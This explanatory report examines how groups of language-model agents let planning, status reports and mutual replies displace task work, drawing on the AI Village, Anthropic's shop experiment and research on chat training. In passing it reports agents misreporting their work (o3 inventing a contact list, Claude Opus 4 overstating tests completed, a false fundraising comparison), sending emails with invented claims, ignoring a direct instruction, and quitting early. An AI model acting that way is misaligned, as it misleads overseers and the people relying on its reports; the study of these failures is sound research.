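# Planning and Discussion Crowding Out Action in Groups of Language-Model Agents

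## What it means for talk to crowd out action in an agent group

An AI agent is a language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, that runs in a loop and can use software as well as write text. Developers increasingly have several agents work on one goal and write to each other, hoping the group will do more than one agent could. Some of these groups spend much of their time on plans, progress reports and replies without getting further with the task. Talk crowds out action when the agents would have achieved more by spending those turns or that time on the task. Counting messages can't establish this, because it depends on what the agents would have achieved otherwise.

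Nearly all the evidence comes from 2025 and 2026. Models from early in that period often behave differently from later ones, so each finding about a group of agents describes the particular models tested at the time.

### One agent's loop

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the ordinary software around the model. The harness supplies the prompt (the text the model reads), the memory and the tools, and it controls when the agent gets a turn. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Other agents run in much the same loop.

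An agent might be asked to repair a web page. The harness gives the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of tools and the repair request. The model can then either write a message or request a tool call, which is an action outside the conversation, such as running code, editing a file or clicking a button. The harness carries out the tool call, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. By repeating this process, the agent opens the file, finds a faulty line, changes it and reloads the page to check whether the repair worked.

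In Codex, the loop continues until the model writes a message instead of calling a tool, for instance to report that the page now loads. Control then returns to the user. Other harnesses treat a message as one more action. The AI Village is a public experiment in which a group of agents has pursued a series of goals since April 2025. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* explains that posting to the group chat is one of the actions its agents can choose, like typing or clicking, and that the loop continues afterwards. The meaning of "turn" therefore depends on the harness. Bolin uses it for everything between a user's request and the closing message, which can include hundreds of tool calls. A narrower sense is more useful for studying groups: a turn is one message or one tool call, and the two compete for a limited number of turns.

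Every result makes the prompt longer, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, called the context window, is measured in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. The harness has to shorten the history before the window fills. Codex replaces a long conversation with a condensed version. The Village harness prompts each agent after every 40 actions to write down what to remember, then adds the note to the agent's memory and starts a new session. An agent that writes "plan agreed" but not which part of the plan is its own may have to ask again.

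Which option a model tends to pick depends partly on its training. Chat training, which uses human or model judgements of single replies, made chatbots helpful and agreeable. Task training is reinforcement learning that rewards a model for finishing multi-step tasks with tools. Most current agents have had some of both.

### Several agents on one goal

Suppose four such agents have to organise a quiz night. Each has its own computer and cannot see the others' screens, but they share a group chat and a folder of documents. An agent can find out what the others have done only by reading their messages or files, so some talk is unavoidable. The AI Village has roughly this arrangement, plus email, according to Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

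Talk here means everything that leaves the state of the task unchanged, including chat, plans, minutes, trackers and status reports. Booking a room counts as action, but adding a row called "book the room" to a shared spreadsheet counts as talk, even though the agent used a tool to add it.

Whoever sets up the group also decides how the agents divide the work. It can be preassigned, meaning that named agents receive their tasks before the start, or self-assigned, meaning that the agents divide the tasks among themselves. Some groups have a lead, an agent that assigns work to the others and collects the results. Some harnesses give agents turns in a fixed order, while others wait for a trigger, an event such as an incoming message. A stop rule ends the run. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) lists the usual kinds: a maximum number of turns, a time limit, a cap on retries, and a budget. If none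 of these covers the loop that the agents are in, the loop can continue indefinitely.

### Four patterns of unproductive talk

The quiz night can stall in at least four ways. The examples are invented.

Agents can keep expanding a plan without acting on it. One agent proposes a quiz with six rounds, another adds sponsors for each round, and a third starts a risk register for the sponsors, but nobody has booked a room. Kozobarich observed of a similar plan in the AI Village that each step made sense on its own and that the failure came from the steps accumulating. This is why no single message in such a thread looks like the mistake.

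An agent can report on its work without making progress. For example, an agent might write "Venue search on track" at ten o'clock and "Venue search still on track, next update at noon" at eleven, without contacting any venues in between.

Agents can get caught up in replying to each other's replies. One agent writes, "Great summary, thank you!" and another responds, "Thank you, glad we're aligned!" This can also happen when the messages have more substance. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) uses the term "reactive loop" for a case in which one agent records a finding, a second writes a follow-up, and the first responds to the follow-up, while the group spends tokens on work that never converges.

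Agents can also wait for one another. The agent designing the poster writes, "Standing by for the final text." The agent writing the text replies, "Standing by for the layout, so I know how long it should be."

These need different remedies. A ban on thank-you messages would end the polite exchange but leave the two waiting agents still waiting. If the poster cannot go ahead until the text exists, and there is no other work to do, the messages the designer sends while waiting waste tokens but don't displace any action.

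### Why the verdict needs a comparison

A high share of talk does not prove crowding out. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks, using models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 4.5 generations. Teams with a lead averaged about 0.39 messages per turn. On financial analysis they scored 63% against 35% for a single agent, because different agents could examine news, company filings and operations at the same time. On crafting tasks in the game Minecraft they scored 28% against 57%. The lead split up a job that one agent could do in three turns, assigning one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see. Kim and colleagues report the average number of messages per turn for each team design but not for each task, so the finance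 teams may have talked more or less than the crafting teams. But messages per turn had no detectable relation to success on its own in their statistical model, which also accounted for the task and the language models' ability.

Suppose the four quiz-night agents have 40 turns each, 160 in all. They send 100 messages and make 60 tool calls, so 62.5% of their turns are talk, and they finish 12 of the job's 20 subtasks. Whether the talk crowded out action depends on how many subtasks one agent would finish with all 160 turns, and how many the same four agents would finish if they sent, say, 40 messages and made 120 tool calls. The table gives three invented possibilities for these two unknown figures.

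| Talkative group | One agent, 160 turns | Quieter group, 160 turns | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 subtasks | 8 subtasks | 9 subtasks | The talk paid. With less of it, the agents duplicate or undo each other's work. |
| 12 subtasks | 10 subtasks | 17 subtasks | The talk crowded out action, and a quieter group is the remedy. |
| 12 subtasks | 18 subtasks | 11 subtasks | The talk crowded out action, but only because there was a group to coordinate. |

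The case where one agent finishes 18 is the easiest to misread. Four agents on this job need their messages, and telling them to talk less would make them do slightly worse. But a single agent with nobody to write to would still have achieved more with the same turns.

The comparison also has to account for budgets. If one agent limited to 40 turns finishes five subtasks, the group's 12 isn't evidence that talk helped, because the group had four times as many turns. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) credits a communicating group with a gain only if it beats a non-communicating baseline that used at least as much of the resource in question. It rules the gain out if a baseline that used no more did at least as well. So if one agent finishes 12 subtasks in 90 turns, the talk brought no gain in finished subtasks for the turns it used. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop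 Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single agents and teams that spent the same number of tokens on thinking before they answered. The single agents matched or beat the teams on questions that require several linked facts, which suggests that many of the advantages others had reported for teams came from extra computation.

Turns are only one kind of budget. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, independent attempts, and calls to outside tools. The framework compares them separately instead of adding them up, because a group can easily do worse on one and better on another. For example, one agent with 160 turns may take about four times as long as four agents working in parallel.

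Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a group whose advantage over independent agents depends on how the two are compared. The group, 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview with a shared forum, searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws and found 266. Independent agents running the same model without a forum found 21. But the group used 27 million tokens, compared with 6.5 million for the independent agents, and about half of the flaws it found were outside the core directories that the independent agents were restricted to. Within the core directories, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

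### What researchers can measure

The simplest measure is the share of turns spent on talk, or a similar measure such as messages per turn. It ignores how useful a message is, even though "I have taken the login page" may save another agent ten turns. It also depends on how the researcher classifies turns. Codex updates its plan through a built-in tool, so counting every tool call as action overstates the amount of action. To classify a turn, a researcher has to look at what it changed, which takes judgement.

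Counting tokens captures the length of messages and, more importantly, the processing needed to read them. *What Should Agents Say?* (2026) points out that one agent's output becomes part of another's input, so later agents have to process earlier messages again. The quiz-night group's hundred messages of 100 tokens each total 10,000 tokens. If the messages are spread evenly over the run and every prompt contains the whole chat so far, an average message appears in about 80 later prompts, and the agents read about 800,000 tokens of chat. Summaries reduce this processing, and so does caching, which lets a provider reuse the computation for an unchanged opening of a prompt. The share of tokens spent on talk can mislead, though, because one long web page or error log can make the same amount of talk look negligible.

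Another approach is to count idle rounds, in which an agent uses tokens or sends messages but completes no part of the task. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) did this for a coding experiment in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*. This measure counts an agent as idle when it is halfway through a long subtask, and as busy when it completes only trivial ones. It also does not distinguish avoidable waiting from waiting that the task requires.

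Finished subtasks come closer to what the task's owner wants, if somebody checks them. Mieczkowski and colleagues let agents report their own subtasks complete, and their system did not verify that the code passed its tests. An outside check helps, but it can still pass bad work. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a text-based fantasy game, it tracked the fraction of proposed code changes that were merged into the shared version. Newer models got most of their changes merged, but the games were bad whichever model built them, with inscrutable interfaces and a pace no human player could follow.

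Efficiency can be measured by dividing results by the turns or tokens used to get them. Kim and colleagues divide the success rate by the number of turns relative to a single agent. Averaged over their tasks, a single agent succeeded 46.6% of the time in 7.2 turns and a team with a lead succeeded 46.3% of the time in 27.7 turns, which makes the single agent 3.9 times as efficient. Measured by success per token, it is 3.1 times as efficient. Neither ratio accounts for how soon a result arrived, and both count all results equally, so a group that does many easy tasks in few turns or tokens will rank above one that does a few hard tasks that mattered more.

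### Four explanations

There are four main explanations for why agents talk when acting would serve the goal better, and more than one can apply to the same group. Chat training may have taught models that a helpful reply is always welcome, so they keep replying in groups where nobody needs a reply. Acting may be hard for them, since a click can miss or a login can fail, while a message nearly always goes through. The agents may not know which of them should act, so they negotiate, duplicate each other's work or wait. The harness may also be the cause, if every message triggers a turn for its recipients and no rule ends the exchange.

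## What long-running agent groups have been seen to do

The AI Village has produced a public record of more than a year of agents working together. AI Digest, a research initiative that follows what AI systems can do, started the project on April 2, 2025. The agents have their own computers, a group chat, internet access and Google accounts. Every few weeks the team sets an open-ended goal, such as raising money for charity, and leaves the agents to divide up the work.

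The AI Village started with four agents running for two hours each weekday. By the end of 2025 it had 11 agents running for four hours, according to Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, the team's own review of the year. In 2026 Kozobarich, an outside observer of the project, counted 27 agents running for eight hours a day. The team gave 16 goals to 19 different models in 2025, adding models as companies released them and retiring some of the older ones. Viewers could write in the group chat until the team closed it to them in the summer of 2025.

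The record shows that certain behaviors can occur in a group of agents, but it is much weaker evidence of how often they occur or why. The Village runs one copy of each model, and that copy carries its notes from one goal to the next, so a habit may come from the model or from something the agent once wrote down. Tekofsky gives the example of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which recorded repeated interface errors in its memory and then expected the next misclick to be a system fault too. Most goals also have no control group, such as a second set of agents with the same goal and less chat. The team has tried a few goals with a single agent, which typically did about as well as the whole Village.

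Many of the details come from AI Digest's online timeline. Claude models wrote its summaries, which carry a warning that they may contain inaccuracies, and at least one summary is inaccurate. In July 2025 the agents had to design and then take a set of tests for open-ended work. According to the timeline, Claude Opus 4 completed more than 50, but Tekofsky reports that the model had completed only a fraction of the number it claimed. The summaries also focus on comic mishaps, so they probably underrepresent uneventful stretches of work.

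### What the agents got done in 2025

The Village's agents did finish some tasks. The table combines results from Tekofsky's review and AI Digest's timeline. The hours show how long the group as a whole ran.

| Goal | Running time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raise money for charity (from April) | 66 hours | $1,984 for two charities |
| Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people (from May) | 48 hours | A live performance in a San Francisco park for 23 people |
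| Run competing merchandise stores (from June) | 31 hours | About $200 in sales |
| Build personal websites (October) | 15 hours | Five agents published sites on their own, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet built a sixth for Grok 4 |
| Reduce global poverty (from October) | 46 hours | A website where people can check which benefits they qualify for, with no known effect on poverty |

In November 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 also started a newsletter that gained 98 subscribers in a week.

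Humans helped with the two earliest results. The charity drive began with GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised most of the money. Viewers prompted and advised the agents in the chat, and were also the main source of donations. Even with this help, the agents tended to write coordination documents instead of fundraising, according to AI Digest's summary.

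The story event nearly stalled over the venue. According to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, the agents spent weeks contacting libraries, a recreation centre and office buildings, and ran into permit rules, closing times and one quote of at least $7,500. Writing to venues counts as action, since any of them might have said yes, but the agents had no cutoff after which they would settle for something simpler. On Day 70 a member of the team told them to stop looking, pick a public park and focus on attracting people. The event took place about a week later.

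During the same project, o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. The other agents believed the list was real and recorded it in their own memories, and the group lost more than eight hours to it. Because of a message, the agents spent some of that time making tool calls to search shared folders for a file that did not exist.

### Plans, spreadsheets and bug reports

The "Global Data Mosaic" is the clearest case of a plan that grew faster than anyone could act on it. The team had offered the agents a tool for asking humans to carry out tasks in the physical world, and encouraged them to think of uses for it. According to Kozobarich, the discussion that followed took five minutes. Claude Opus 4 proposed a collective artwork visible from a satellite, and Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested a more feasible scavenger hunt. The agents then called each other's ideas "brilliant" and kept adding to them, until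 the plan included time capsules buried around the world, environmental sensor readings, surveys of civic infrastructure, QR codes at every location and a launch that followed the sun across 24 time zones. o3 started on a flowchart and planned an analytics dashboard.

The agents worked on the Mosaic during a three-day holiday between goals in August 2025, so they weren't neglecting an assigned goal, and five minutes of chat takes little time. The group consisted of o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. AI Digest reports that they spent two full days trying to share a link to a Google Form that only o3 could open. A human eventually found the right address, but some of the agents then couldn't type in the form. A modest scavenger hunt would probably have needed a form too, so the size of the plan doesn't explain the delay. Still, the four agents had committed to collecting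 data on several continents when they couldn't share a form with each other.

o3 and GPT-5 had a more lasting habit. Tekofsky writes that both were notorious for neglecting assigned goals in favour of spreadsheets, "for weeks on end". In one week of August 2025 the agents were supposed to complete as many online games as they could, and o3 spent it scrolling through its browser history in search of a spreadsheet. A count of tool calls would record o3 as busy all week. Because two models had the habit, one agent's peculiar memory notes are a less likely cause. The two shared a chat and documents, however, and both came from OpenAI, so they are hardly independent cases. GPT-5.2, which joined late in 2025, had not shown the same behaviour by the time of Tekofsky's review.

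Chat helped agents in the games competition score higher. Agents announced which games they were beating, and others switched to those games and scored more than they would have alone. When the Village team reran the competition without letting agents share information, each agent stuck with the first game it had landed on. This is one of the few times the team compared a group that talked with one that didn't. The helpful chat consisted of only a few messages, each containing a fact that another agent could use immediately.

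Debate week, at the start of September 2025, is harder to judge because debating is itself a form of talk. Seven agents (o3, GPT-5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1) had the goal of forming two teams and debating while one agent judged. The debates took place in the chat, so speeches there counted as action and preparation did not. AI Digest's *Form two teams and debate each other, while one agent judges* records ten completed debates, on subjects such as universal basic income and autonomous weapons, with some well-argued speeches. The agents also wrote long preparation documents, and on the second day a member of the team advised them to skip these and do everything in the chat. Agents kept missing their turns to speak, partly because they were busy preparing on their computers and partly because they had set 30-second limits that were too short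 for them.

The agents then turned from debating to documenting software faults. On the third day the team reminded them of their goal and told them that nearly all the "bugs" they had reported before were their own misclicks or misunderstandings. The agents still spent much of the last two days building bug trackers, testing supposed faults and writing memos to the administrators. By their own count, they could not reproduce 48% of the faults they tested. Nobody measured how the week's 15 hours divided between debating, preparing and documenting, so the number of debates, ten, is the only firm figure. The agents kept working on the trackers after a direct instruction to return to the debates, so it is hard to attribute all of this work to confusion about the goal.

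Later that month the agents spent two weeks on an experiment with human volunteers to find out whether an AI's personality affects how far people trust it. They planned to collect 126 responses but got 39, partly because platform errors and CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to block bots) hindered recruitment. The agents then discovered that they had never built the different conditions they meant to compare, which Tekofsky describes as a missing control condition. Without that comparison, the responses could not answer their question. Recruiting 39 people was still an achievement for agents working without humans in the chat. The human team had to step in only to stop them from unintentionally misleading people about payment and ethics approval. Having one agent check the finished survey against the plan might have saved the study, but it isn't clear that less planning would have.

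### An election and two public projects in 2026

AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week's goal!* describes how, on January 5, 2026 (Day 279 of the Village), the team asked the agents to elect a leader to choose the week's goal. Several Claude and Gemini agents proposed voting procedures, and GPT-5 drew up a timetable with a Google Form as the ballot, but nobody published the form. The agents waited past their 10:35 deadline and at 11:25 switched to voting in the chat, where each could approve more than one candidate. DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro tied with nine approvals each. DeepSeek-V3.2 won the runoff seven votes to one and chose making an interactive fiction game as the group's goal.

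The agents could have voted in the chat from the start. But the team had announced the goal at ten o'clock, so the unpublished ballot delayed them by at most 85 minutes in a week when the Village ran for 20 hours. Repairing the game took far longer. The agents spent three days on four rounds of fixes, and each of the first three left problems or created new ones, such as links that led nowhere and endings that didn't work. They released the game about half an hour before their deadline.

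That spring the Village held an anniversary fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders. The agents included Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They worried that people would not trust a campaign run by AI, so they adopted the motto "Verify the rails, not the custodians." It meant that donors should check the official donation links and public receipts instead of relying on the agents' good character. Kozobarich judged that the agents put more effort into building and publicising these checks than into reaching potential donors.

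The agents' own announcements fit that description. On Day 371, when the campaign had raised $115 from three supporters, Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026) reported in a forum post that the agents had begun broadcasting a machine-readable record of the campaign to a network for other agents. Three days later, on what was then the final day, gemini-3-1-pro (2026), in *FINAL COUNTDOWN*, put the total at $235 from six people and said the campaign had beaten "last year's benchmark of $232", although the 2025 agents had raised $1,984.

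Donations continued after that deadline and reached $510. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) attributes the drop from the previous year mainly to a smaller human audience. Viewers could no longer join the chat, and a fundraiser run by AI was no longer much of a novelty. The agents also promoted the fundraiser mostly to other AI agents, having spent the previous week on websites where agents post. On one blogging platform with 37 writers, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. GPT-5.4 repeatedly searched the Village's history to monitor it, which the AI Village team regarded as a new kind of busywork.

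The agents would not necessarily have raised much more by spending less time on verification. As gemini-3-1-pro (2026) explained in *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*, the administrators had forbidden unsolicited outreach to humans. They had good reason, since in late 2025 Claude agents had tried to send about 300 emails promoting the benefits website and a puzzle game, most of them with invented claims about charity partnerships or users. The agents could still use social media, but they hesitated to create accounts, and GPT-5.4 attracted barely ten followers on Twitter. With so few permitted ways to reach donors, the checks may have displaced little outreach. The agents also produced several websites, a quiz and a promotional video, but they made few of these for people who had money to give.

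An event in June 2026 went more smoothly, with newer models and more human help. The team put Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.6 in one chat room and asked them to organise a public gathering. Larissa Schiavo, an experienced event organiser, offered them two venues. The agents chose one and she had signed the rental agreement by mid-afternoon, whereas in 2025 the agents had searched for weeks without a shortlist. AI Digest's *Village Echoes* reports that 15 of the more than 70 people who had signed up came five days later, and that visitors added 13 pieces of their own to a display the agents had built.

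Eleven other agents, in a second room, had the goal of surprising each other. By the end of the night their gallery contained 253 web pages, many of them about the first room's event. One page marked the moment the host began to speak, and another marked the first visitor's contribution to the display. The pages probably took little away from the event, even though the amount of reporting looks excessive, because organising the event was the first room's job. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made many of the pages, also helped by hiding two spam entries on the display shortly before the event opened.

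### Waiting and stopping early

Some agents in the Village have filled their turns with announcements that they were doing nothing. During election week, Gemini 2.5 Pro posted "I am waiting" messages every 45 seconds. Its memory already listed this as a flaw, and it wrote that it had "repeatedly failed to stop" cluttering the chat. In May 2025, the same agent had sent more than 40 messages in a row saying that it would now stop using its computer, until a team member intervened. Other agents can add to the clutter by asking for reports. The magazine Shaastra describes 15 agents testing a video game they had built. When a GPT agent struggled to level up, a DeepSeek agent appointed itself taskmaster and demanded status updates every 30 seconds.

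Agents have also stopped working when there was work to do. GPT-4o repeatedly went idle during the 2025 charity drive. Claude Sonnet 4.5, after a run of short sessions with technical problems, promised several times to make progress and then quit 80 minutes before the end of the day. Kozobarich notes that stopping can spread when one agent announces that it is wrapping up and others do the same. The team eventually set up the harness to send idle agents an automatic nudge. Sonnet 4.5 went back to work only after several nudges.

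Repeated pauses can mean that an agent has given up or that it has nothing useful to do, so a nudge is a blunt remedy. In its summary of a week in September 2025 when the agents helped each other with recurring problems, AI Digest counted Gemini 2.5 Pro's silence of over 175 minutes as a breakthrough. At the June 2026 event, the harness nudged GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 for pausing repeatedly. They did have something to do that evening, because guests were waiting for a welcome. Opus 4.8 took 69 seconds to answer its first cue because it was condensing its memory, and Kimi K2.6 missed its cues more than once.

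Kozobarich traces both overproduction and early stopping to open-ended goals, which don't specify when the work is finished. The agents instead rely on signs of their own, such as a complete set of documents or a colleague's farewell. This explanation fits the fundraiser better than debate week, when the agents had a plain description of what to do and a person repeated it to them.

### Hall's constitution experiment

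Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, asked AI agents to write themselves a constitution to guide them in making policy recommendations. Kozobarich recounts that the text grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000 and became "illegible" and "unwieldy". The agents had incentives to produce substantive policy, but they spent more time debating the process than making policy. They kept elaborating even after writing a passage that warned against becoming "bogged down in process at the expense of action".

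The warning shows that a model can describe this failure without avoiding it, which is evidence that simply telling agents to be aware of it is not enough. Some growth in the constitution was to be expected, since a group that finds a gap in its rules will naturally add a clause. The fiftyfold growth is striking, but Kozobarich does not identify the models or compare the group with one that had a short, fixed constitution, so how much policymaking the growth displaced is unknown.

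In a simulation called TerraLingua, agents had to move around a virtual world and gather resources, and they could leave written artifacts for others to find. In one condition, the researchers encouraged the agents to be more creative and make new kinds of artifacts. Kozobarich reports that the agents then produced more of them at first, but put less effort into navigating and gathering, and their society became less stable.

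### Anthropic's shop

Anthropic has run a small shop in its San Francisco office with an AI agent called Claudius as shopkeeper, and later opened branches in New York and London. *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's second report on the experiment, covers a period when the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius had lost money when it worked alone on the older Sonnet 3.7, so Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs gave it a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and received reports in a chat channel the two agents shared.

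Staff sometimes woke to find that the two agents had been chatting all night. Their messages had drifted from business to "eternal transcendence", with each agent congratulating the other on an ultimate and final achievement and then adding another. One message reviewed a stretch of 12 hours and 47 minutes. Unlike the similar thank-you loop in the quiz-night example, this exchange really happened, and both agents were built on the same model. It probably did little direct harm to the business, since an office shop has few customers at night. Anthropic eventually stopped the rambling with more forceful prompts.

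The daytime work of the manager, Seymour Cash, is better evidence of whether the extra layer of talk was worthwhile. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways fell by half. But it approved requests for leniency towards customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which lose the shop the whole price of an item. The shop largely stopped having loss-making weeks in this period, though Anthropic suspects this may have happened despite the manager. Several other things had changed at the same time, including the model, the prompts and the tools, so the sales figures don't show whether the manager helped.

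Anthropic gives more of the credit to procedure. In the first phase, Claudius tended to answer requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. The new prompts made it research both before replying. Prices rose and waiting times grew longer, but the quotes were realistic. A third agent, Clothius, designed and ordered custom merchandise. It was also more successful than the manager, and many of its products made a decent profit. Anthropic thinks this was partly because Clothius's job was clearly separate from Claudius's, which left Claudius free to concentrate on food and drinks.

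## The view that chat training rewards talk

Chat training may explain why agents in a group keep writing to each other. It rewarded models for good replies and never for leaving a message unanswered. On this view, the Village agents that called each other's ideas "brilliant" and kept extending the Global Data Mosaic were doing what their training had rewarded, because each addition was a good reply to the message before it.

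### How a reply earns its reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way to train a base model, which has learned only to continue text, into a chatbot. A company has people compare pairs of replies to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. It uses their choices to train a reward model, which scores replies. The chatbot then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

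Chat training scores a reply before anyone acts on it. If a user wants to organise a quiz night, the chatbot might write a plan with six rounds, a timetable and a list of venues to call. The plan scores well if it reads well. Nobody calls the venues, so the plan earns the same reward whether or not it would have worked.

In chat training, people choose between one reply and another, so they never get to reward silence. Nama, Mendi and colleagues (2026) argue in *When2Speak* that this kind of training assumes a response is always warranted. A language model also has to produce output whenever the software gives it a turn, so it can stay silent only if developers provide a way to do so. Nama and colleagues used a symbol that stands for silence. They generated 16,000 group conversations with two to six human speakers and an AI assistant, and trained several models to predict at each turn whether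 the assistant should speak.

In models with at least 4 billion parameters, a combined measure of how well they made this choice rose by 60% on average. The training also made the models too quiet, and they missed about half of the moments when they should have spoken. Reinforcement learning with different penalties for interrupting and for missing a moment reduced the misses to about a fifth. Models can evidently learn to stay silent, which suggests that their earlier training had not taught them to. But GPT-4 Turbo wrote the conversations and was instructed to have the assistant speak one to three times in each. The trained models therefore learned to match another model's timing, and nobody tested whether this helped a group get more done.

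The harness can also prevent a model from staying silent. *People Making Conversation* (2026) tested voice assistants at points where a person had paused without finishing. The commercially hosted systems stayed silent at no more than 2% of these pauses, because their software requests a reply as soon as it detects the end of speech. PersonaPlex and Moshi, which can listen and speak at the same time and aren't forced to answer, stayed silent at 22% and 39% of the pauses. They still spoke at most of them, so forced turns can't fully explain why models speak during pauses. Because these two models are different from the hosted ones, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the software.

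### One reward per reply or one per task

Write *x*ⱼ for the conversation before turn *j* and *y*ⱼ for what the model does at that turn. Chat training tries to make the score *r*(*x*ⱼ, *y*ⱼ) high at each turn separately. Over a run of *K* turns, the model's total is

*r*(*x*₁, *y*₁) + *r*(*x*₂, *y*₂) + … + *r*(*x*ₖ, *y*ₖ).

Task training gives one reward, *R*, for the whole run, such as 1 if the agent booked a room and 0 if it didn't. The table shows invented scores for two four-turn runs under both kinds of training.

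| Turn | Talkative run | Reply score | Active run | Reply score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plan with six rounds | 0.8 | Contacts a venue: "Full that night" | 0.3 |
| 2 | Longer plan with sponsors | 0.9 | Contacts another: "Too expensive" | 0.3 |
| 3 | Progress report | 0.7 | Contacts a third: "Free on Friday" | 0.5 |
| 4 | Summary and thanks | 0.8 | Books it: "Booked for Friday" | 0.8 |
| Sum of reply scores | | 3.2 | | 1.9 |
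| Task reward *R* | | 0 | | 1 |

The talkative run gets higher reply scores than the active one but a lower task reward. Its advantage in reply scores comes mostly from the early turns, when the active agent has only bad news to report.

A common form of reinforcement learning compares a run's reward *R* with a baseline *b*, such as the average reward of similar runs, and applies the difference to every turn, so nobody has to judge individual messages. If one run in four succeeds, *b* is 0.25. Training then strengthens each turn of the successful active run with a weight of 0.75 and weakens each turn of the failed talkative run with a weight of 0.25.

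Rewarding an agent only for completing its task only weakly teaches it to be brief. An agent that books the room after sending twenty thank-you notes still receives a reward of 1, so training strengthens the notes along with the booking. To discourage the notes, the reward has to include a penalty for talk. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, a successful run with 2,000 tokens of talk receives 0.8 and one with 500 tokens receives 0.95.

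In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) tested a reward of this broader kind on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They simulated how a conversation with a user might continue after each possible reply, then scored the result by combining success at the user's goal with a judge's rating of the interaction and subtracting a penalty for tokens. On a document-writing test, looking one to three turns ahead produced better documents with fewer tokens than rewarding the immediate reply. One of the immediate rewards had the same components, so the difference came from looking ahead.

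On maths problems, the best version of the trained model raised the share of correct answers from 11.0% to 16.5% and cut output from 3,400 to 2,370 tokens per conversation. Prompting the original model to ask questions raised the share to 12.5% and cut output to 2,900 tokens. In a trial with 201 people, the trained model increased their satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%.

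These results show that scoring single replies can make a conversation longer than it needs to be. But Wu and colleagues set out to correct models that answered too soon, when asking what the user wanted would have saved several rounds of revision. An agent trained the same way as those models may send colleagues unnecessary replies and also be slow to ask them necessary questions. The experiment also paired one assistant with one user and aimed partly to satisfy that user, so its savings may not carry over to agents that share a task.

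### Long answers and what has changed

Early reward models favoured long answers. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports a strong correlation between length and score across 4,000 replies. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues trained models with a reward based purely on length. This reproduced most of the improvement that RLHF had brought over models trained only on example answers. Such training would reward a model for turning a short plan into a long one.

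Some of the preference for length was reasonable. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often want detail, such as supporting evidence when they ask an open question. The preference becomes a problem when a model learns to add words without adding detail.

The bias toward longer answers has since weakened or reversed in several reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem came with a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words and a padded version of the correct answer of about 477 words. A model with no length bias would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not it was padded. An older model did no better than chance with the short correct answers but usually picked the padded ones.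 Several newer models scored correct answers lower when they were padded. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for length, and had apparently overcorrected.

Length bias is therefore a poor explanation for talkative agents in 2026, unless their developers used much older reward models. The broader argument still stands, because a reward model that penalizes long replies still scores only replies, and even a short message such as "Thanks, all clear!" takes a turn.

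Fein and colleagues found that other biases persist. All five reward models scored a confident wrong answer higher than one that expressed doubt, and the correction that worked for length did not fix sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. In a group of agents, such biases could favour "Venue search on track" over "I haven't contacted anyone yet", and praise for a colleague's plan over an objection to it. This is an extrapolation, because the tests used questions with known answers and a single reply to each.

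### When models talk only to each other

If chat training makes models accommodating, the effect should be easiest to see when no human is there to steer them. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had a customer agent and a seller agent negotiate over hotel rooms, cars or industrial supplies. Each agent had its own instructions, private information and tools, including one for ending the conversation. They paired 22 customer models or settings with three sellers, for 66 configurations. With a fourth scenario, a medical consultation, the experiment produced more than 2,500 conversations.

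The researchers looked for echoing, in which an agent abandons its role and starts to speak for the other side. A customer agent might begin to describe the hotel's packages as if it worked there. They used GPT-4o to check each completed conversation for echoing, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 91% of a sample of 150.

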